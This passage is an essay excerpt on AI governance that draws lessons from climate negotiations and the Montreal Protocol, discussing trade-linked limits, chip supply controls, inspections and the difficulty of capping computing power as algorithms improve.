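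Agreement among scientists does not guarantee action. By 2020, global emissions were 62 per cent higher than when climate negotiations began in 1990, despite five full IPCC assessments. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that campaigners relied too much on facts and fear, and neglected people's everyday worries. At the UN meeting on AI governance, an appeal about AI's effects on children drew the loudest applause.

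### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol may be a better model for AI than the Paris Agreement. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals in fridges and spray cans. Governments agreed to it only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and before the cause was fully understood. At first they promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

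The Montreal Protocol had binding limits that became stricter and a link to trade, both of which Gardiner wanted in a successor to Kyoto. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. People alive at the time also had a strong selfish reason to act, because a thinner ozone layer raises the risk of skin cancer.

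Several of these conditions hold for AI. A few companies build the most capable models, just as a few companies made most CFCs, and only a few companies can make the advanced chips that the models need. Countries that controlled the chip supply could sell only to countries that accepted inspections and limits on training. A country that wanted AI for its hospitals and factories would then have a reason to accept these terms, even if it didn't care about later generations.

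The comparison is weakest on substitutes. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, so people could keep using fridges. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper or better than unsafe AI, and suggests that controls on nuclear weapons may be a closer model. An AI treaty would also need a measurable quantity to limit. Inspectors can measure tonnes of CFCs and perhaps the computing power in a data centre. But better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same chips, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power to stop the risk from rising.
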